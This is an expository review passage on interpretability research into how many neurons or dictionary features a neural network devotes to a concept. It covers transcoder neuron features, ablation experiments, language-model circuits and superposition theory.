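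The number of features per concept, across all layers, ranged from 121 for "female" to one for "scandal", with 80 for "marriage", 77 for "society" and 74 for "male". The features for "male" and "female" had almost the same mean average precision (0.309 and 0.304), but six of the seven highest-scoring features in the model were for "male", including the best, which had an average precision of 0.74. The feature counts probably include some information more than once, because each layer adds its output to that of the layers before it. If the model represents "male" in layer 3 and passes it on unchanged, the dictionaries for layers 4 to 8 can each have a feature for it too.

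### Features that match single neurons

A transcoder's features have the same kind of inputs and outputs as neurons, so we can check how much the two differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 publicly available transcoders. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely matched those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. As before, they treated the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate units.

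Such matches would hardly ever occur by chance. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 of these signed units, and their directions have 2,560 dimensions, so even the best match for a random direction would usually have a similarity below 0.1. In most of the transcoders, the matching features also formed a separate cluster, which makes the threshold less arbitrary than most in this field.

Neuron features are a small part of a typical dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. In one dictionary two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the features and 64% of the activations at a threshold of 0.6. Shabalin and Piotrowski say in summary that neuron features account for over half of the activations in late layers. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, the share ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and was over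 half in seven of them. It was usually lower in early layers.

Nearly every neuron has a matching feature if the dictionary is large enough. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a match in a dictionary of 32,000 features, and 93% had one in a dictionary of 256,000. This count compared only decoders. In another dictionary of about 256,000 features, matched neurons had a median of two features, usually one for positive activations and one for negative. For concepts represented by such neurons, the number of features per concept will be close to the number of signed neurons.

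But a neuron feature is not an exact copy of its neuron. In the same layer, it typically fired about a third as often, even when the neuron counted as active only if it was among the 32 strongest. To test how much cleaner this makes the features, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked it which of the two units a new excerpt activated. Neurons did about as well as features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Some of the apparent advantage of learned features therefore comes from ignoring weak activations, which an experimenter can also do with neurons by raising the cutoff.

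### Features that change between training runs

Most of the other features depended on the random numbers that training started from. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had one with a similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder:

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Recurring features that match a neuron |
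|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features, to about the number of signed neurons in the layer. The result was similar for two sparse autoencoders trained on the output of the same layer, where 83% of neuron features recurred but only 1.2% of other features did.

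Many of the unstable features had hardly changed during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up roughly at right angles to their random starting directions, while the other features' encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder's output and the original layer's output respond to small changes in the input. The agreement, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone.

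The training method makes a large difference, however. A JumpReLU dictionary of 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of its stable features were therefore not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not establish what they are. The two researchers also increased the number of neuron features by initializing each encoder close to a neuron's direction instead of a random one. This raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster.

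Two dictionaries can give similar totals for a concept even if their features don't closely match, as with neurons from different models. Researchers can check whether the totals agree by repeating the count on several dictionaries trained from different starting weights, and can report separately how many features recur.

### What transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than the same number of active neurons. But when each was used to replace the layer, the strongest neurons, with a small trained correction to their output, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. Some of the detail that a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

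Transcoders are clearly better at isolating very specific concepts, as the word-pair test showed. For the Russian word for "red", the transcoder had features that each combined two to four neurons, and some responded only to the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts separately. A dictionary can contain a feature for "red" because the model uses that combination of neurons as a unit, or because it is a convenient way to reconstruct the layer's output.

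## Testing a count by removing or changing neurons

A neuron can be selective for a concept without affecting the network's output. Suppose a neuron fires for every dog and for nothing else, but the next layer gives its output a weight of zero. The neuron would meet every criterion for selectivity, yet switching it off would not change any of the network's answers. The objection that grandmother cells may have no causal effect raises the same problem for brains. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test for an effect by switching off only the neurons in question.

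### How to run the test

Ablating a neuron means fixing its output at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the input. To test a count of, say, 30 dog neurons in an image classifier:

1. Rank the neurons by their selectivity for dogs, using one set of images.
2. Ablate the top $m$ neurons together and run the network on new images, without retraining it. (Retraining would let other neurons take over.)
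3. Measure the loss of accuracy on dogs and, separately, on everything else.
4. Repeat with many random sets of $m$ neurons that are about as active for dog pictures as the chosen ones.
5. Plot the losses against $m$.

The loss on everything else shows whether the damage is specific to dogs. The random sets are necessary because any network gets worse if it loses enough neurons. They should match the chosen neurons in activity because removing nearly silent neurons would do little harm whatever they represented.

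If the network uses all 30 neurons, the loss on dogs should rise well above the other losses as $m$ approaches 30, then rise more slowly. The curve can also flatten early because accuracy on dogs has already fallen to chance. The probability the network assigns to the right answer can keep falling after that point, so it is a useful second measure.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers identified the units in an image network that were selective for a domain, such as faces or scenes. They then set all of these units to zero in seven layers at once and, without further training, measured the drop in accuracy for each category.

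A neuron can be removed by setting it to zero or by fixing it at its average activation. If its activation normally stays between 4 and 6, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and the damage may come from that strange value. Using the average avoids this problem. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that the average did more damage than zero in a network trained on small photographs. One possible reason is that many neurons are usually silent, so zero is a normal value for them, while the average adds a weak false signal to every image. Reporting results from both methods is safest.

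### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of neurons is necessary for a task if performance collapses without it, and sufficient if performance survives when all the other neurons in the layer are ablated. The necessary set and the sufficient set can be completely different.

Take two neurons, A and B, that both have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. A neuron in the next layer adds their activations and reports a dog if the sum exceeds a threshold. The table shows what happens to pictures of dogs:

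| Neurons still working | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Dog reported | Dog reported |
| Only A | Dog reported | Dog missed |
| Only B | Dog reported | Dog missed |
| Neither | Dog missed | Dog missed |

Neurons A and B are perfectly selective whether the threshold is 0.5 or 1.5, but ablating them one at a time reveals their role only when it is 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, removing either neuron does no harm because the other still works. An experimenter could conclude that neither neuron matters, although the network can't detect dogs without at least one of them.

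The gap between the size of the smallest sufficient set and the number of neurons that must be removed to do any damage grows with the number of copies. If there are 20 identical dog neurons and any one of them is enough, these numbers are 1 and 20. Ranking neurons by the damage caused by removing each one alone would put these 20 at the bottom of the list, while ranking them by selectivity puts them at the top. Even with the selectivity ranking, the loss on dogs stays at zero until $m$, the number of neurons removed, reaches 20.

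Dropout, a training method, can encourage this kind of redundancy. It switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network must learn to work without them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could do this by copying information to just enough other neurons. They used 10%, 20% or 30% dropout to train networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some networks were trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the dropout rate, then deteriorated much faster than networks trained on the true labels.

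### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues made the best-known argument against the importance of selective neurons. They studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured each neuron's selectivity using the class-conditional mean index, then ablated each neuron alone and recorded how much the network's overall test loss increased.

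A neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablating it caused. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective neurons did no more harm than ablating others. Results were similar for mutual information, which can be high for neurons that carry information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work.

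Depth may explain part of the CIFAR-10 correlation. Selectivity rose in later layers, while ablations did more harm in early ones. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

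Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to particular classes. They removed single neurons from AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet and measured the drop in accuracy for each class. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With equal numbers of test images per class, overall accuracy is the average over the classes, so a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

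Removing another neuron, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing just that neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some classes will drop by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such large drops. With 200 test images per class, if removing a neuron changed whether the network was right on a random 5% of images, for better or worse, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, it would lose about 10, so a 10-point drop would be much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space, which harmed the worst-hit class less than removing single neurons did.

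In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing more selective neurons did less harm to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more harm to the class that suffered most. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict that class from how well a neuron matched labelled concepts. It was right for 39% of neurons in networks it had not seen, compared with under 1% for a random guess. Even so, a neuron's concept labels often fail to reveal which class depends on it most.

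Removing groups of neurons lowered accuracy more than removing single ones. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever neuron lowered that class's accuracy most. The class's accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and over 40 after ten, while removing random sets of neurons had almost no harmful effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

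Training with dropout can make a layer depend less on any single neuron. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer. Its accuracy was 2% lower, but removing any one neuron from that layer reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class much less. The layer also had far fewer concept detectors by Network Dissection's criterion. Single neurons in the layer before it became more important, so dropout seems to have shifted some of the specialisation there.

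*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study whose results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when it ablated neurons one at a time. When the study ablated many neurons together, the results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. One would expect this difference if selective neurons partly duplicate each other.

### Training networks to be less selective

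Ablation can only reveal what a finished network depends on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn class-selective neurons in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

Mean selectivity is the average class-conditional mean index over the neurons in each convolutional layer, averaged over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. These are the results for an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

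| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from $\alpha = 0$ |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

When Leavitt and Morcos moderately reduced the network's selectivity, its accuracy rose by two percentage points. They could remove about two-thirds of its selectivity without lowering its accuracy, but even the smallest increase in selectivity they tested made it significantly less accurate. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two points.

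A network might satisfy the penalty without really changing what it represents, for example by rotating the layer so that mixtures of neurons are selective instead of single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. It hardly changed there, so those layers still had selective mixtures.

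Another way is to add a constant to every activation. Adding 1 would lower the patchy neuron's index from 0.82 to 0.29, but the neuron would separate its class exactly as well as before, and the next layer could easily subtract the constant. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos also compared the networks using a measure that ignores added constants and rotations, and still found that the penalty had changed what the layers represented.

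### Which claims are compatible

The main findings of the three studies are compatible because each study measured something different. Removing one selective neuron usually has little effect on average accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. A network that depends on such neurons could also have learned to work without many of them if it had been trained differently.

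Researchers disagree about whether selective neurons are worth studying. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* suggests that class selectivity may be a red herring for understanding how networks function. This goes too far for counting neurons per concept, because a count describes one trained network, and the results of Zhou and colleagues show that some trained networks do depend on individual selective neurons. However, the results of Leavitt and Morcos suggest that an equally accurate network could have a very different count.

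Selectivity for a class also differs from selectivity for a concept. Like the collar neuron, a perfect snow detector could look mediocre when judged by class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to neurons selective for features like snow.

### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency in the VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on other images. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The first accuracy is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

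| Neurons still working | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 neurons make up 4% of the layer. The network lost 89% of its advantage over guessing when they were removed, and kept 88% when only they remained. The set is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts, given the rest of the network. Ski resorts were typical of the 365 scenes. On average, accuracy was 53.0% without a scene's 20 most important neurons, and with only those 20 it was 3.6 points lower than the full network's.

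The ranking measured the damage from removing each neuron alone, so it could have missed neurons that had exact copies. But if the layer had contained many spare copies, removing 20 neurons would not have brought accuracy so close to chance.

These results do not mean that the layer has 20 ski resort neurons, because Bau and colleagues chose the number 20, and the four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With 20 neurons listed for each of 365 scenes, the average neuron is on 14 lists. The neurons that mattered for many scenes also matched labelled concepts best, which makes sense if the network recognises scenes from the objects in them.

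### Switching neurons on

An experimenter can increase a neuron's activation as well as remove the neuron. Bau and colleagues did both in networks that generate pictures. In a network that draws churches, removing 20 tree neurons eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. Where a removed tree had hidden part of a building, the network drew that part.

Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, but only in reasonable places. It could replace a window with a door, but it produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The door neurons were therefore not sufficient to produce a door, because their effect depended on what the other neurons represented at that position.

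### About 100 neurons for verb agreement

Ablating neurons one by one is slow in a large language model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every sentence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used attribution to estimate the effect of every neuron at once, then tested the highest-scoring neurons by ablation.

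Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. The attribution of a neuron $v$ is

$$\Delta v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences and the second factor is the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation. A neuron scores high if its activation depends on whether the subject is plural and if that activation affects the choice of verb. Arora and colleagues simplified the model's nonlinear steps when they calculated the slopes, which made the estimates better and faster, but they did the final ablations in the original model.

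The selected neurons form a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Two scores measure how well it does so:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{only circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{without circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

The subscripts give the neurons left working, with all the others fixed at their averages. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient and should be 1. Completeness tests whether it is necessary and, despite the name, should be 0. If the model's preference is 4 with all neurons working, 0 with none, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 with everything except the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

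Arora and colleagues report that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on this task, and that about 200 bring both scores close to perfect. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. Two hundred is about 0.04% of the model's neurons, and the number of distinct neurons is probably lower, because a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", for instance, a neuron that responds to plural nouns is counted at both "secretaries" and "near".

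The circuits made from neurons were about as small as those made from dictionary features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix many neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues found the same advantage in two Gemma 2 models.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

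Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B can first work out that the state is Texas. Attribution selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

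| Group | Neurons | Did changing the group change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

Researchers tested a group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. The answer therefore depends on a separate step from city to state, and a very small set of neurons can change that step. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

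This is good evidence that these neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has only two neurons for Texas. The researchers selected the groups by hand and chose a multiplier for each. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also push it well outside its normal range. Applying equally large changes to random sets of active neurons would show how easily the answer changes in general. The "state" group could have failed because its neurons are irrelevant or because they have working duplicates elsewhere.

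A follow-up from October 2026 partly supports using neurons in circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski used neuron attribution to trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, and found neurons related to distress and apology. They also compared neuron circuits with circuits made from transcoder features. In the last third of the layers, features that match single neurons made up at least 40% of the transcoder circuits for all but one of the transcoders tested, so the two methods often find the same units.

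Neurons did not do best in every comparison, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of the influence on an answer passes through the selected units instead of through the part of the computation those units fail to reproduce. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons on this measure, but TopK transcoders did not. Because many neurons are polysemantic, ablating a "Texas" neuron may also damage other abilities, and a test with only Texas questions would not reveal that damage.

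### Why a circuit is not a count

A circuit for a task contains neurons for several concepts. The 257 neurons in the Texas circuit include neurons for Dallas and for capitals, so not all of them should be counted as neurons for Texas. Similarly, the neurons for ski resorts respond to snow and trees.

A circuit can also omit neurons that are selective for the concept. For example, a neuron that responds to Texas politics might not affect which capital the model names. Attribution from pairs of sentences omits still more neurons, because one that responds equally to "parent" and "parents" has a $\Delta v$ of zero and is left out of the agreement circuit, even if the model needs it to recognise the subject as a noun. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from their later circuits because they were active on every input.

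The size of a circuit also depends on a cutoff. For the state capitals, a neuron had to account for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers to be included. A lower cutoff would include more neurons, many with tiny effects.

To test a count for Texas, an experimenter can start with the neurons selective for Texas and ablate them in many different tasks, such as naming the state's capital, listing its neighbours, placing Houston on a map and continuing a story set on a Texan ranch. If ablating a neuron hurts only one of these tasks, the neuron probably serves a narrower concept than Texas, or a step specific to that task. The best candidates for the count are neurons whose ablation hurts most of the tasks but does little harm to the same tasks for Ohio.

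## Why some concepts get more neurons than others

A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 codes that use one neuron, 499,500 that use a pair and about 166 million that use three. A network can therefore represent far more concepts if it gives each one a small group of neurons instead of a neuron of its own. But the groups overlap, so some concepts can be mistaken for others. The number of neurons a concept gets depends on this trade-off, how much the concept matters for the task, and chance during training.

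### How many concepts fit

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove an upper limit on the number of concepts. They study sparse autoencoders, so their "neurons" are dictionary features, but the limit applies to any kind of unit. If each concept has its own set of at most $k$ of the $d$ units, there can't be more concepts than there are such sets:

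$$\text{number of concepts} \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}$$

If each of $C$ concepts is assigned a different set of $k$ neurons, and $k$ is much smaller than the total number of neurons $d$, then $d$ must be at least about $(k!\,C)^{1/k}$. A million concepts require a million neurons if each concept has one neuron, about 1,414 if each has two, and about 182 if each has three.

Zhang and colleagues warn that different sets of neurons can respond to the same inputs. If neurons 1 and 2 always fire together, for instance, the sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} respond identically. The formula counts both sets, but the network can't use them to represent different concepts.

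A concept's position among other concepts also affects how many neurons it needs. A neuron that sets negative sums to zero fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one neuron can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary fits between them. If other concepts surround it, several neurons have to fire together to identify it, each excluding the concepts on a different side. Even this fails if an input without the concept lies on the straight line between two examples of it, because any neuron that fires for both examples also fires for every point between them.

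Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial concepts in two dimensions. They ranked the units of a sparse autoencoder by F1 and counted a concept as detected if the top few units all fired. For a concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.41 with one unit to 0.89 with seven. For a concept at the edge, a single unit reached a perfect score in one autoencoder, but in another the best unit scored only 0.48 and three units together scored 0.996. A concept can need several units because of its position, or because training put the boundaries in the wrong places.

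The type of autoencoder mattered too. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes of photograph and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ordinary units, 13 of these 15 concepts scored highest when several units had to fire together. When they included TopK autoencoders, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single TopK unit. Only the most strongly activated units in a TopK autoencoder fire, which helps exclude other concepts.

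### Why an intermediate number can be best

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of overlap. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that are either on or off, and each concept has $m$ of them, chosen at random. Ten concepts are active at a time, and the next layer treats a concept as present if all $m$ of its neurons are on. If we treat the neurons as independent, the chance of falsely detecting an absent concept is about

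$$\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{1000}\right)^{10}\right)^{m}$$

The outer bracket is the chance that a given neuron is on because of the ten active concepts.

| Neurons per concept | Share of neurons that are on | Chance of a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 20 | 18% | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 65 | 49% | $7 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 300 | 97% | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
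| 600 | 99.99% | 94% |

When every concept gets more neurons, more of them have to be on by accident to cause a false detection, but each neuron is also more likely to be on. False detections therefore become less common up to about 65 neurons per concept and more common after that. In a network that represents 10,000 concepts, one neuron per concept gives about 100 false detections per input, while 20 neurons per concept give practically none.

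The best number of neurons per concept depends heavily on how many concepts are active at once. It falls from about 65 with ten active concepts to about seven with 100, and even then the chance of a false detection is 0.8%.

The calculation also assumes that neurons are perfectly reliable. If each neuron fails to fire 5% of the time, a rule that requires all 20 to fire misses 64% of the concepts that are present. Requiring only 15 of the 20 reduces misses to about 0.03% while keeping false detections below one in ten million. A network with unreliable neurons may therefore benefit from giving a concept more neurons than it needs to tell concepts apart.

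The groups of neurons in real networks aren't random either. Training can give overlapping groups to concepts that never appear together, and it can protect important concepts more than others.

In this example, the error is lowest when almost half of the layer is active. Estimates for the human medial temporal lobe are under 1%, so minimising false detections can't be the only consideration in a brain. Rolls and Treves discuss another, memory storage. An associative memory stores pairs of patterns, so that one pattern recalls the other. If a fraction $a$ of the inputs is active in each pattern, their simplest model can store about $1/a$ pairs without interference. When neurons have a firing threshold, the number of patterns the network can tell apart grows as $1/a^2$, so reducing $a$ from 10% to 1% multiplies that number by 100.

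This advantage depends on the learning rule. It disappeared in one of Rolls and Treves's models, in which neurons had no threshold and learning also weakened connections from inputs that were less active than average. They also give reasons not to use just one neuron per memory: a code spread over several neurons can tolerate noise, complete a partial pattern and survive moderate damage.

### Importance and frequency in toy models

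The calculation gave every concept the same number of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, let training decide how to divide a small network among concepts, which they call features. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover it:

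$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^T h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance $I_i$:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and ignored the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

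Rare features can share space because they seldom appear together. Suppose a network has to store two features in a single number. It can store only one of them, or it can store one as positive values and the other as negative values. If each feature is independently present with probability $p$, storing only one causes errors whenever the other is present, a fraction $p$ of the time, while sharing causes errors only when both are present, a fraction $p^2$ of the time.

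When the two features are equally important, the average loss from sharing in this model is $p^2/3$. Ignoring one feature and always guessing its average value gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, so sharing is better if $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. This limit is lower if the second feature is less important, because sharing also causes errors in the first. If the second feature has a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing is better only when each feature is present less than 16% of the time. At a hundredth of the importance, the limit is about 2%.

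Elhage and colleagues also took a network with five features in two dimensions, where each feature was present 5% of the time, and made one feature more or less common. When it was more common, it pushed the others away and got more space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it completely. Dictionaries likewise tend to omit rare concepts.

It also matters which features occur together. The networks tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles. If there wasn't enough room, they sometimes merged two features that always occurred together into one direction. A count would then assign the same neurons to both concepts.

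### From directions to neurons

The compressed numbers in these models aren't really neurons, because rotating them makes no difference to the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version that sets negative values in the middle layer to zero, which gives the individual neurons a special role. It had ten features of decreasing importance and only five neurons:

| How often each feature is present | Best solution found |
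|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features have one neuron each |
| 20% to 50% | The three most important features have one neuron each, and the next three share two neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features has a different pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the last solution uses every possible two-neuron code.

The solution with eight features gives more neurons to important features. One neuron indicates whether a feature belongs to the more important half. Each feature in that half also uses three of the other four neurons, while each less important feature uses only one. But at 20% to 50%, the most important features have one neuron each, and one of the less important features uses two. An important concept may therefore have more or fewer neurons than others, depending on how rare the features are.

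These solutions may not be typical, because for each one Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. They also point out that setting negative values to zero does not help this network, and that the trained network will not do so where it can be avoided.

Their next model did need this step, because it had to compute the absolute value of each feature. The usual way takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so the model's 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 of the 100 input features. When features were present 30% of the time, each neuron still served a single feature. At 1%, the most important features mostly had neurons to themselves, while some other neurons each served many of the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron served many features.

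Some neurons in this model had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of their strongest activations came from the main feature, while their weaker ones came from a mix of features. Many neurons in real networks look similar, and with a high threshold, such a neuron would count only towards its main concept.

### A limited budget of capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these outcomes as the division of a limited budget. If $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, its capacity is

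$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, 1/2 if it shares a dimension equally with one other feature, and 0 if the network doesn't represent it. The total capacity of all features can't exceed the number of neurons.

Training reduces the loss, so it should give capacity to the features where that capacity reduces the loss most. If the benefit of adding capacity to a feature falls as the feature gains more, features share neurons, and capacity is divided so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for each. If the benefit rises instead, splitting capacity is wasteful, and each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

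Scherlis and colleagues work out exact conditions for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is a feature's importance. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the features, which is high if they are usually zero and occasionally large. It also depends on a threshold $\lambda$, which rises as more features compete for the same neurons:

- A feature gets no capacity if $v_i$ is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$.
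- It shares neurons if $v_i$ is between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$.
- It gets a full dimension if $v_i$ is above $\lambda$.

For features with evenly distributed values, $k$ is 1.8 divided by the probability that the feature is present. The range of importance in which features share neurons therefore widens as they become rarer:

| How often each feature is present | Kurtosis | Ignored if importance is below | Full dimension if importance is above |
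|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| 10% | 18 | $0.12\,\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| 1% | 180 | $0.011\,\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

The model rescales rare features to take larger values when they appear, so a feature's overall effect does not change as it becomes rarer. In ordinary data, a rarer concept usually has less effect on the average loss, so its $v_i$ would be lower.

A feature's capacity can stay the same while its number of neurons changes. Rotating a layer, for example, leaves every feature's capacity unchanged but can spread a feature from one neuron to all of them. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all features that share capacity form one large group, so each neuron responds to many features and each feature uses many neurons. A minor concept in that group can have less capacity than an important one but more neurons. This is one reason to be careful about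 inferring a concept's importance from its neuron count. English has fewer language-specific neurons than other languages in the models Tang and colleagues studied, but it is probably no less important to those models.

The way training measures errors can also decide whether a concept gets any neurons. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks with 100 features and fewer than 100 neurons. Networks trained on squared errors learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. In networks trained on the fourth power of the errors, features shared neurons, which let the networks learn all 100 about equally well.

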